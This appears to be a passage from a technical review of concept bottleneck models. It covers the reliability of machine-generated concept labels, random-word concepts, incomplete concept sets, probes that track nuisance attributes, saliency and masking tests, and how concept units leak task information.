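Surprisingly, the labels are best for details of plumage and worst for plain coloured shapes. Debole and colleagues suggest that the computer-generated pictures were too unlike the labelling models' training data. LLaVA may also have done better on birds because its prompt named the species before asking about the wings. If the reference labels were the voted ones, as is usual with the 112 concepts, LLaVA could match many of them from the species alone. On CelebA, the same prompt would state the person's gender before asking about lipstick, so the answer could depend on gender as well as on the picture.

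The reference labels also have problems. Debole and colleagues treat them as expert annotations, but the bird labels came from workers who were not experts. The CelebA concepts include "attractive" and "big nose", and a labeller can't be right or wrong about those until someone sets a cutoff. A mismatch in the table may therefore come from a problem with the reference labels, much as early thermometers disagreed with touch because touch was unreliable.

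The measured accuracy of concept labels also depends on how they are checked. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, built a concept model on Grounding DINO's labels and compared those labels with CUB's. They found a precision of about 0.72 and a recall of 0.97, so by their count more than a quarter of the "present" labels were wrong. Debole and colleagues found that only 3% were.

Debole and colleagues then trained concept models on labels from the different sources. On CUB, the model trained on human labels had an F1 of 0.69 for species and a concept score of 0.91. The model trained on CLIP's similarity scores did almost as well on species (0.68), but its concept score was 0.25. The model trained on Grounding DINO's labels scored much higher than the CLIP model on concepts (0.79) but lower on species (0.60). On CelebA, every model reached at least 0.95 for gender, while concept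 scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.75. Someone who chose among these models by task performance would often have picked one with poor concepts.

Debole and colleagues describe the concept scores as areas under the ROC curve, a measure on which guessing gives 0.5. If so, a score of 0.25 would mean that the units ranked the images backwards, which seems unlikely for so many models. The scores are therefore safer for comparing models than for judging any one of them. The LLaVA version was also small, and Debole and colleagues expected larger models to label better, so the table is weak evidence of what a model from late 2026 could do.

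Research on labelling text shows that better models would not remove every problem. Pita describes a study in which Ashwin and colleagues had four language models label 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 themes that sociologists had defined. The best model reached an F1 of only 0.41, and for ten themes its errors varied with who was speaking, such as whether they were a refugee or a host. A conventional classifier trained on the sociologists' labels had this problem on one theme. Random errors partly cancel out over many examples, but a concept unit can learn errors like these as if they were part of the concept.

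The wording of the prompt can also change the concept. When researchers asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each moral concern, it identified about 15% of the comments that people had marked as "authority". In another study, the prompt listed all the concerns together, and GPT-4 applied "authority" so freely that fewer than a fifth of its "authority" labels were correct. In practice, a machine-labelled concept is whatever the prompt and the labelling model together pick out, so an evaluator would need both to know what the name refers to.

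Pita argues that agreement between a language model and human annotators shows that labels are reliable but not that they are valid, because people and models can make the same mistake. In a study of speed-dating transcripts, ChatGPT's ratings of attraction correlated with human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of ratings correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details.

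When a language model also supplies the names, some of them can't apply to a photograph. Debole and colleagues found "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" in published vocabularies for classifying birds. The vocabulary of Srivastava and colleagues included "a trackpad or mouse", although their method discards any concept for which Grounding DINO never draws a box. If that was the final list, the detector must have drawn a box for this concept in at least one bird image.

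### Random words as concepts

A model can classify images accurately even when its concept names don't describe them. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced GPT-3's bird descriptions with random strings of one to five English words. CLIP scored each photograph against each string, and a linear classifier predicted the species from the scores. With 512 strings, the classifier was as accurate using random words as using GPT-3's descriptions. With 256, random words were still nearly as accurate, but with 64 they were much less accurate.

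They think the reason is geometrical. CLIP turns each photograph and each phrase into a list of numbers, 512 of them in the version they used. A concept score measures how far the photograph's list and the phrase's list point in the same direction. Unrelated phrases point in nearly unrelated directions, so 512 scores contain almost all the information in the photograph's original 512 numbers, just as you can recover a position on a map from its distances along any two different directions. The classifier can then use almost everything in CLIP's description of the photograph, whatever the phrases mean.

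Srivastava and colleagues proved a version of this. Suppose an image network outputs d numbers, and each of k concept units computes a random weighted sum of them, with no training at all. Take any linear classifier that works directly on the d numbers, with weights w. On average over the random draws, the best linear classifier on the k units reproduces its output with a squared error of at most

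λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²

when k is smaller than d. Here λ is the largest variance of the network's output in any direction, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Half as many units as numbers halves the bound, and once k reaches d the error is zero. The proof covers only linear units and linear classifiers, but both are common in concept models.

As a remedy, they proposed limiting how many concepts the label predictor may use. Their "number of effective concepts" is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class, and they recommend comparing models at a value of five. Random units often perform poorly at that limit. With CLIP as the image network, random units identified 25.4% of CUB birds, compared with 60.4% for the model they proposed.

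It doesn't always work, though. When they used an image network that had already learned to classify CUB's species, random units reached 68.9% with the same limit of five. An established method whose concepts had sensible names reached only 53.5%, and their own model reached 75.8%. The network had probably separated the species so well that almost any mixture of its outputs would tell many of them apart. A fair comparison therefore needs random units built on the same image network and held to the same limit on concepts.

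Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) reported a similar-sounding result in *Waffling around for Performance*, but it supports a narrower conclusion. They took CLIP prompts such as "waffle, which has a round shape" and replaced the descriptions with random words or strings of characters. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 58.57%, compared with 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 57.34% with no descriptions. The experiment shows that the descriptions helped mainly by varying the prompt. It doesn't show that a model can recognise waffles from random text alone, because the word "waffle" stayed in the prompt and CLIP could still match the picture to it.

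A sensible name may still be accurate, and a unit that scores photographs against "yellow head" may well respond to yellow heads. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" did better than random words when few were used, but worse when many were used, because their vectors point in similar directions. Meaning seems to matter more once the layer is too small to copy the photograph's information. But since random words can also produce high task accuracy, high accuracy is not evidence that the names are correct. Even when a model clearly beats one with random units, the result shows only that its units carry more useful information, which could be about something other than what they are named for.

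### When the list leaves something out

A set of labels can be accurate and still omit something the task requires. Let C be the true values of all the named concepts for an image, and Y the answer. The conditional entropy H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains once you know the concepts. If it is zero, the concepts determine the answer and the list is certainly complete.

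If it is above zero, the list may or may not be at fault. The stricter test is whether I(Y;X|C) is above zero, meaning that the image would still tell you something about the answer once you knew every concept. If so, the list is incomplete. The two quantities are related by

H(Y|C) = I(Y;X|C) + H(Y|X,C),

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains when you have both the image and the concepts. The two conditions differ only when that term is above zero.

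Suppose a combination of concepts fits crows and ravens equally well, so H(Y|C) is 1 bit for those birds. If the photographs are sharp enough to identify the species, I(Y;X|C) is also 1 bit and the list of concepts is incomplete. If they are silhouettes that could be either bird, I(Y;X|C) is zero and the list is complete for those photographs, even though nobody can identify the species. If each photograph leaves you 90% sure, the image adds about 0.53 bits of information and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. Uncertainty also remains when radiologists give different grades to the same knee X-ray, because no list of visible findings could remove their disagreement.

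Whether CUB's 112 concepts are complete depends on which labels you use. With the voted labels they are, because every species has its own combination, so H(Y|C) is zero. With the workers' original labels, the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained identified only 37.5% of the birds, while standard concept models that start from the photograph exceed 70% when trained on the voted labels. This suggests that the photographs contain a lot of information that the concepts leave out, but it doesn't prove it. One worker's labels are not the true values of the concepts, and Saralajew and colleagues treat the 37.5% as a rough reference point rather than an upper limit.

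Some of the missing information was in the concepts that Koh and colleagues dropped. When Yan and colleagues gave a linear classifier all 312 original labels, it identified 47.4% of the birds, though their set-up differed in other ways. The 112 concepts that Koh and colleagues kept, which Debole and colleagues list in full, cover brown, grey, yellow, black, white and buff, and blue for the forehead and crown. None covers red, so no unit can record that a bird is red. The largest size is "medium", so nobody could turn the imagined crow into a raven by setting its size to "large".

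Messick's term "construct underrepresentation" describes a score that misses part of its own attribute, as when spur labels omit small spurs. The name "bone spurs" is then misleading, and the remedy is to relabel the images. The absence of red is a similar problem, but here a whole concept is missing from the list. Every remaining name can still be accurate, but the prediction suffers, or the model gets the missing information through units with other names, which some researchers consider necessary. The remedy is to add the concept.

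An evaluator has to check separately for wrong labels and an incomplete concept set, because fixing one problem can make the other worse. The vote in CUB made the concept set complete by giving every photograph of a species the same labels, even where those labels were wrong.

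## Why accurate concept prediction does not show what a unit measures

Even if the label "black wings" appears on every photograph that shows black wings and on no other, a unit could match every label and still measure something besides the wings. Ayal Klein gives a short proof of this in *Decodability Is Not Validity*.

### Two perfect scores

Let T be 1 if a bird has black wings and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be 1 if it has a black tail and 0 if it doesn't. Here the tail is the nuisance attribute. Now compare two scores:

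s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1.

If α is 0.4, s₂ gives 1.4 to a bird with black wings and a black tail, 1 to a bird with black wings only, 0.4 to a bird with a black tail only, and 0 to a bird with neither. Every black-winged bird scores at least 1 and no other bird scores above 0.4, so any threshold between those values separates the two groups perfectly. But repainting only the tail changes s₂ by 0.4 and leaves s₁ unchanged.

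Klein states the result in terms of AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, a common way to grade a score without choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both s₁ and s₂ have an AUROC of 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and with α below 1 the tail never raises a pale-winged bird's score above a black-winged bird's.

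Larger values of α do change the order, but AUROC barely falls when the two features usually occur together. Suppose nine in ten black-winged birds have black tails, nine in ten other birds don't, and α is 2, so the tail counts twice as much as the wings. The score now ranks a bird with only a black tail above a bird with only black wings. If we pair a random black-winged bird with a random other bird, this error occurs in just 1% of pairs (0.1 × 0.1), so the AUROC is still 0.99. A score based only on the tail would have an AUROC of 0.90.

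### Rewriting the food and watching the service score

Klein tested how much this matters in practice by training probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's internal activity while the network's weights stay fixed. Each probe took the activity at one of seven depths, averaged it over the text, and computed a weighted sum.

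The tests used four pairs of concept and nuisance. In restaurant reviews, the probes had to detect whether the writer liked the service, and the nuisance was whether the writer liked the food. In short biographies, they had to tell surgeons from nurses, and the nuisance was gender. The other two pairs used product reviews, where the probes had to detect a negative opinion. The nuisance was negation words ("not", "never") in one pair and first-person words ("I", "my") in the other.

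Klein selected the training texts so that concept and nuisance matched in 90% of them. This is close to the natural rate for the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons were men and 91% of the nurses were women. For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 standard probes, varying the depth, fitting method and settings, and then looked at those whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within 0.01.

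Klein then needed versions of the test texts in which only the nuisance changed. Crowd workers had already rewritten the restaurant reviews to reverse the opinion of the food. For the other settings, a language model swapped names and pronouns, or made changes such as turning "Would recommend" into "I would recommend". The same model and a second one then compared each original with its edited version in all four settings, without being told which was which or what should have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both models judged that the named concept was the same, the text was still fluent and no other important meaning had changed. For comparison, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

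The table gives the average shift in the score as a fraction of the gap between the two classes. A shift of 1 would mean that rewriting the text about food moved the "service" score as far as changing the service from bad to good.

| Concept / nuisance | Edits both judges accepted | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 41% | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse / gender | 93% | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
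| Negative opinion / negation | 58% | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative opinion / first person | 68% | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Each range covers probes that were equally accurate. With Qwen, 65 of the 70 occupation probes were equivalent to the best in accuracy, yet changing the person's gender moved some of their scores more than four times as far as others. Placebo edits typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap, so rewording alone doesn't explain the larger shifts. This comparison is less secure for the restaurant reviews, because the crowd workers rewrote more of each review than the placebo edits did. The negation probes were fairly insensitive to their nuisance variable, so an accurate probe can also be selective.

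AUROC did not show which probes were selective. Among the competitive probes, its rank correlation with the size of the shift ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings. Checking that the probes responded to their own concept did not show this either. When crowd workers reversed the opinion of the service, the near-best probes all moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, as they should, but their shifts for food edits ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. All of them would count as valid measures of service under Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition.

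The judges were imperfect. Only the restaurant reviews had human labels, which confirmed 94% of the accepted edits there. Two other language models rated a sample of the accepted negation edits, and one judged 12% of them wrong and the other 22%. However, filtering the edits didn't create the effect, because the shifts on restaurant reviews were larger when Klein included every edit.

Most of the effect came from the correlation in the training texts. When Klein retrained the probes on texts where concept and nuisance were unrelated, the average shifts for near-best probes fell to within 0.08 of zero in three settings and to between 0.02 and 0.28 for restaurant reviews with Qwen. The natural association between the two attributes matters much less, as the product reviews show. Negation goes with negative opinions in ordinary reviews and first-person writing doesn't, yet under the same artificial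 correlation the probes picked up first-person writing at least as strongly as negation.

In the restaurant reviews, some sensitivity to food remained even after this retraining. With Qwen, individual scores still typically moved by a quarter of the gap, though the increases and decreases largely cancelled out. This may be partly because the models represent good food and good service in similar directions, so a probe for one also picks up some of the other.

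An engineer can reduce the shift without editing any texts. Klein chose among the standard probes by their AUROC on mismatched texts only, such as reviews that praised the food and complained about the service. With Qwen, this reduced the shift from 0.69 to 0.54 for restaurants and from 0.22 to 0.13 for biographies, and it lowered AUROC by no more than 0.012 on average in any setting. When the candidates included probes from which Klein had removed the nuisance direction, the shifts fell to 0.34 and 0.03. This check needs labels for the nuisance, and it isn't enough by itself, because a score that measured only the opposite of the food opinion would have a perfect AUROC on mismatched texts.

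### From probes to concept units

The proof applies to any score, including a concept unit's. The experiment tested probes on frozen models, so its numbers could be quite different for units that train along with their network. Like a probe, a unit in an independently or sequentially trained CBM learns from concept labels alone, and its last step is usually a weighted sum of features. But training the unit also shapes those features. It could give wings and tails separate features, which would make the unit more selective than a probe. When wings and tails nearly always match, though, a shared "black bird" feature already gets almost every label right, so separating them would barely reduce the concept loss. The cause that Klein identified, correlation in the training data, should therefore carry over to concept units, but the size of the effect has to be measured again. Unlike a contaminated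 probe, a contaminated unit also immediately affects the label predictor, which takes the unit's value as an input.

The same problem occurs in image models. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained ordinary probes for 148 kinds of object on a frozen image network. For each object, they collected pictures that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing it. They then trained a second probe for the same object using only those pictures as positive examples, so a second probe for "horse" never saw a horse in training. In tests on the real objects, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

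Some of that 74% may be legitimate, since a cow that a probe mistakes for a horse shares features with horses. But when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated pictures to show what the ordinary probes respond to, the pictures also contained a lot of background, such as roads for "car" and grass for "horse".

Correlation can also mislead an evaluator in the opposite direction. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) examined a skin-cancer classifier whose training images never included a particular microscope artefact. When they added the artefact to the test images, a standard probe assigned it more importance the more often it appeared with melanoma. The probe was picking up a correlation in the test set that the classifier could not have learned.

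### Where in the image the score comes from

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked at concept units directly. They trained models on the CUB birds with the same 112 concepts and λ as Koh and colleagues, then drew saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributes to a score. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a meaningless image (here, random noise), turns it into the photograph in small steps, and adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel along the way.

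The saliency map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg with each of three saliency methods. The models had predicted the concepts correctly in all of these photographs, so concept accuracy did not reveal the problem. The problem occurred in both the joint model and the independently trained one. The task loss does not train an independent model's encoder, so learning from concept labels was enough to cause the problem.

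*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) introduced a benchmark to measure how common the problem is, which a few example photographs can't show. It scales all the birds to the same size, finds the region each concept score comes from, and checks whether that region matches the body part that annotators marked. According to Saralajew and colleagues, most concepts in standard models failed this check with all eight image networks tested.

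These results depend on the saliency maps being accurate. A deep network mixes information from across the image, so a position in a later layer may not correspond to the same position in the photograph. Gradients also describe the effect of tiny changes to pixels, which may differ from the effect of giving the bird different wings. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods were unsuited to concept models.

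The maps have some value, though, because they look worse for some models than for others. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained concept models on computer-generated pictures of three playing cards, with one concept per card. When the cards appeared in many combinations, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the right card. An identical network trained without a concept loss spread its relevance over all three cards.

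Furby and colleagues then used only six fixed hands, so that some cards, such as the two and the four of hearts, always appeared together. Most of the maps now missed the right card. The exceptions included the four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands. These models had the worst maps but the highest average concept accuracy, at 99.99% compared with about 99.9% in the other versions. This suggests that the bird results come at least partly from the data. Bird features also occur in fixed combinations, and the voted labels sometimes refer to parts that are not visible.

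### Covering part of the bird

A researcher can avoid saliency maps by covering part of the image and seeing which scores change. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest part of the image that is enough to determine the concept. Covering the tail should change the score for "black tail", but covering the head should not.

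They blacked out the area around one body part at a time and measured the average change in the concept scores, which run from 0 to 1. In a standard model trained on CUB, covering the part that a concept names changed its score by 0.113, and covering an unrelated part by 0.107. In a concept embedding model, the changes were 0.035 and 0.034. The standard model did better on photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were whole objects such as bowls and spoons (0.144 against 0.095). In case the black patches were themselves misleading, they also tried filling the covered area with an average colour, which made little difference for the birds.

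Low averages are partly expected here, because most of the 112 concepts are absent from any given bird, and covering a crow's wing shouldn't change the score for "yellow wings" much. But a selective unit would still respond more when its own part was covered than when other parts were, and these units hardly did. Raman and colleagues also looked separately at confident predictions about tails and found that even large masks barely changed them.

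Saralajew and colleagues also found that the scores of a concept embedding model barely changed when they covered the relevant part. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, erased the bill from a photograph of a bird, and their model still gave high scores to concepts describing the bill. Two of those scores stayed high after they removed the whole head.

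A harsher test by Raman and colleagues deserves less weight. They drew squares and triangles at several places in an image, with the shape in one place unrelated to the shapes elsewhere, and trained networks that identified every shape correctly. They then searched for the change outside a concept's region that would move the concept's score the most. In their deepest networks, such changes could move a score by more than 0.9. But the search can produce images unlike any the model would be given in use, and ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable to similar attacks. When they compared ordinary test images in which a concept had the same value, the largest differences in its score averaged only 0.06, as long as training had included at least half of the possible shape combinations.

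### When two concepts almost always occur together

A unit that predicts a hidden feature in the masking tests may be making a reasonable guess. If nearly all birds with black wings and black backs have black tails, then "black tail" is still the best guess when the tail is covered, and an experienced birdwatcher would guess the same. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes the same difficulty with text: if a researcher deletes a patient's race from a medical question but leaves the name, a language model may infer the race from the name. Replacing the detail with a different one is a better test than removing it, because the model can then use the stated value instead of inferring a missing one.

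How much a black-tail score should depend on wing colour depends on how clearly the tail can be seen. Suppose nine in ten black-winged birds have black tails, and one in ten pale-winged birds do. If the tail is hidden, the probability of a black tail is 0.9 for a black-winged bird and 0.1 for a pale-winged one, so the score should depend heavily on the wings. Now suppose the tail is in plain view and looks white, and that this appearance is 1,000 times as likely with a white tail as with a black one. For the black-winged bird, the odds of a black tail fall from 9 to 1 in favour to 9 in 1,000, a probability of just under 1%. For the pale-winged bird, the probability is about 0.01%, so the wings should now make almost no difference to the score.

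So it is an error for the score to follow the wings when the tail is visible. Painting the tail white can reveal this error because the tail stays visible, which it doesn't when covered. Klein's restaurant edits are more like painting the tail than covering it, because the review still expressed an opinion of the service after a crowd worker rewrote the part about the food. A shift of more than half the gap is therefore hard to excuse as a sensible guess about missing information.

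Heidemann and colleagues produced a clear case of the error with computer-generated scenes of simple solids. They varied how often two shapes, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles), appeared together in training, then tested the model on scenes where the two were uncorrelated. Accuracy for the torus stayed high. Accuracy for the icosphere held up until the training correlation reached about 0.9, then dropped, and with less training data it dropped at lower correlations. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, the model detected the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1%. The icospheres were visible in the test scenes, but the model had evidently learned to use the torus to predict both shapes.

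If two concepts are as correlated in the test data as in the training data, test accuracy won't reveal that a unit predicts one by detecting the other. If the concepts agree in 98% of images, such a unit can be 98% accurate. A unit that detects the right concept but makes random mistakes on 3% of images is only 97% accurate, so an engineer who chooses by accuracy will choose the first unit, even though it is wrong in every image where the concepts differ.

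Raman and colleagues extend this argument to several correlated concepts. Suppose there are s clues, each present in at least a fraction β of images, and each giving the right answer with probability at least 1 − α when it is present. They show that some predictor can then use the clues alone and have an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s.

With five clues, each present in half of the images and right 98% of the time, the limit is about 5%. The formula assumes that the clues are independent, but the colours of a bird's parts are related, so the limit is a rough estimate of the risk rather than a guarantee.

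It can be hard to tell which concept a unit depends on, even with edited images. In a dataset of German traffic signs, Heidemann and colleagues studied the concepts "number 1" and "number 2", which had a correlation of 0.64. The model was less accurate on "number 2" when only one of the digits was present, which suggested it was using the 1 to detect the 2. But erasing the 1 hardly affected either score, while erasing the 2 changed both. The researchers suspected that other features were involved. The results also varied a lot between training runs.

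Some researchers think models should make more use of the relations between concepts. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, point out that people routinely rely on these relations, and they consider it a fault when a model's internal representations don't reflect them. Their method uses the relations to make an expert's corrections more effective, by filling in uncertain concepts from those the expert has supplied.

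This is compatible with asking units to be selective, provided that the inference happens in a separate step. If the tail unit measures only what the photograph shows and a later step infers hidden tails from the wings, a user can tell observations from guesses, but not if the encoder mixes the two. If a model infers "bone spurs" from "joint space narrowing", a radiologist who sees high scores for both will usually treat them as two findings that support each other, and so count one finding twice.

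The harm done by inferring one concept from another depends on why the two go together. "Yellow belly" and "yellow underparts" are among the most strongly correlated concepts in CUB, and a bird's belly is part of its underparts, so inferring one from the other will rarely go wrong. Being a surgeon and being a man are correlated because of who has been hired, and a score that relies on this correlation will tend to be wrong about women who are surgeons. These exceptions are often the cases where someone wants a human to check the model.

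When two concepts always occur together in the training data, the labels can't show which of them a unit measures. The remedy is to find or make images that contain only one of them. Heidemann and colleagues had some early success with training a separate network for each concept and giving extra weight to images that contained only one, but this also requires such images. Until someone has tested the unit on such images, a name that covers both concepts, such as "black wings and tail", would be more accurate than either name alone.

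## How concept units come to carry unintended information

A "black wings" unit that also responds to tails gives the label predictor information that its name doesn't mention. Some of that information would be there anyway. If black wings and black tails usually occur together, even a perfect wing unit is some evidence about the tail. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore counts only the excess over the true concept. Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the value of its unit and Y for the task label. The unit has task leakage if

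I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y),

and inter-concept leakage if, for some other concept j,

I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

Suppose that C and Y are independent fair coins. C is whether a bird has black wings, and Y is which of two species it belongs to. A unit named "black wings" gives these outputs:

| Black wings (C) | Species (Y) | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

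With a threshold of 0.5, the unit predicts C perfectly. The true concept carries 0 bits about Y because the coins are independent. But each output occurs with only one combination of C and Y, so an output of 0.8 means that Y is 0. The unit therefore carries the full 1 bit about Y. If Y were another named concept, such as "black tail", the same four numbers would be an example of inter-concept leakage.

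A linear label predictor cannot fully use that bit from this unit alone. Y is 1 when the unit outputs 0.9 or 0.2, and Y is 0 at the other two outputs, so no single cutoff separates the species and the predictor gets at most 75% right. If a second unit reports C as a plain 0 or 1, the predictor can subtract 0.7 × C from the first unit's output. The result is 0.2 when Y is 1 and 0.1 when Y is 0, so the predictor can classify every bird correctly. A model with 112 related units offers many chances for this kind of subtraction.

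Both definitions assume that the concept label is correct. With CUB's voted labels, a "black legs" unit could take its score entirely from the bird's head and still have no leakage, as long as the score matched the vote. The definitions also compare only amounts of information, so a unit could lack some of what its concept reveals about the answer, carry an equal amount of other information about the answer, and still count as having no leakage. Almudévar and colleagues rule this out with a stricter condition, that the unit should give no further information about the image once you know the concept.

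### Pressure from the task loss

Joint training can favour a unit like the one in the table. The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the unit gives to the correct value. This unit's loss is 0.105 when p is 0.9 and 0.223 when p is 0.8, an average of 0.164. A unit that output exactly 1 or 0 would have no concept loss, but the label predictor could then only guess Y, at a task loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If the label predictor can decode Y from the leaky unit, the task loss falls to almost zero. The leaky unit then has the lower total loss for any λ, the weight on the concept loss, below about 4.2 (0.693 / 0.164). Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for their bird dataset, far below that threshold.

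Raising λ shrinks the score differences that the best code uses, but it doesn't remove the incentive to encode extra information. If the unit used 0.999 and 0.998 in place of 0.9 and 0.8 (and 0.002 and 0.001 at the other end), its average concept loss would be 0.0015, and λ would have to exceed about 460 before encoding only the concept gave a lower total loss. A person would see no difference between 0.999 and 0.998. A label predictor that takes logits would receive 6.9 and 6.2, a gap nearly as wide as the one between the logits of 0.9 and 0.8.

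Unintended information can also be encoded across several concept units. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. The encoder can score "fur" slightly above "tail" when it detects a cat and slightly below when it detects a dog, so the label predictor can distinguish the animals by comparing the two scores.

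They trained joint models on CUB with different values of λ. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 raised species accuracy from 75.4% to 82.1%, but the share of photographs with all 112 concepts predicted correctly fell from 47.7% to 0.1%. At λ = 0.1, species accuracy was just as good (82.7%) and concept accuracy had not fallen (47.9%). Better image features might explain part of the gain at λ = 0.1, but if the units were leaking, their concept accuracy did not show it.

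### Why sequential training leaks as well

To remedy this, Margeloiu and colleagues had suggested training the encoder without the task loss. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this isn't enough. They used a subset of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with equal numbers of odd and even digits but no 4s or 5s. The model's task was to tell odd from even, and its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both labels were therefore "absent" for every image in training and testing, so they could not help with the task.

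Mahinpei and colleagues trained an encoder on these labels, froze it, and trained a second network to predict the answer from the encoder's two probabilities. The second network got 69% of the test images right, where guessing would give 50%.

The encoder was never trained on a 4, so it had learned only to output low "is a 4" scores, which can't have reflected a resemblance to a 4. The scores still differed slightly between images because a network computes them smoothly from the pixels, and once they are all near zero, the concept loss does little to even them out. In this model, the scores roughly followed each image's position along the direction in which the images varied most (a correlation of −0.72). A classifier that used only that position could tell odd from even 86% of the time.

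So the task loss doesn't have to reach the encoder, as long as the label predictor learns from the encoder's actual outputs.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, produced the four-value example almost exactly. They drew points from four clusters in a plane, one for each combination of C and Y. The clusters fell in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) along the direction that separates C = 0 from C = 1, the same order as the unit's outputs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. An encoder that learned only C gave more extreme scores to points further from its boundary, so each cluster got its own range of scores. A simple classifier could predict Y with 86% accuracy on average from the soft score, but with only 50% accuracy from the hard score.

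The amount of leakage also depends on engineering choices unrelated to what the concepts mean. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, three mutually exclusive concepts divided up a plane. A network given the true concepts predicted the answer correctly 74.5% of the time, and one given each point's two coordinates reached 99.3%. A sequential model reached 95.9% when its units passed on raw scores, but 89.5% when a sigmoid function first converted the scores to values between 0 and 1. The raw-score encoder had done little more than distort the plane slightly and attach concept names to its directions. As Mahinpei and colleagues point out, a "tremor" unit that predicts Parkinson's disease well is therefore poor evidence that tremor itself predicts the disease.

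### Meaningless concepts, soft and hard

The same paper repeated the digit test with random concepts, each true for images on one side of a random plane through the space of pixel values and false for the rest. The images showed only 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was again to tell odd from even. The soft units were the outputs of a sequentially trained encoder, and the hard units were zeros and ones.

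| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude from the hard column that leakage may be a problem whatever form the units take, but by the definitions above, only the gap between the columns is leakage. A concept's true value here is the side of a random plane that an image falls on, and that value is itself some evidence about the digit. As with the random words, a long enough list of concepts can predict the answer whatever the names are. Hard units reduce leakage, but they don't correct a wrong name.

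### Honest uncertainty

Some of what the definitions count as leakage is only a unit's justified uncertainty about its concept. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the input gives no clue to the concept C when the label Y is 0 and makes C obvious when Y is 1. C by itself carries no information about Y, but a well-calibrated unit outputs about 0.5 when Y is 0 and near 0 or 1 when Y is 1, so its output reveals Y.

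Their remedy, Monte Carlo dropout, is meant to keep the uncertainty and remove the rest. It runs the encoder many times at prediction time with random neurons switched off, converts each result to 0 or 1, and reports the average. On the dataset with informative uncertainty, this gave a task accuracy of 95%, compared with 52% for ordinary hard units. On the four clusters, where any accuracy above 50% must come from leakage, it gave 50%. Averaging the probabilities without first converting them brought the leakage back (84%). All the tests used artificial clusters or handwritten digits, so they give little evidence of how well the method would work with 112 bird concepts.

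### Missing concepts

Leakage can bring a much larger gain in accuracy when the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent random numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. They defined three concepts, each recording the sign of one number, and then left out the third. The two remaining signs determine the answer when they agree and leave it to a guess when they differ, so the best possible accuracy from them is 75%, with an AUROC of 0.875. A jointly trained model with only those two concept units exceeded 90% accuracy and reached an AUROC of 0.999.

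When one of the three concepts was missing, each of the two remaining units predicted the missing sign with an AUROC of about 0.75. A unit that carried only its own concept would score 0.5. Even with all three concepts in place, each unit predicted the other two signs with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67. Joint training may be the reason, since any information a unit carries about the answer is also information about the other signs.

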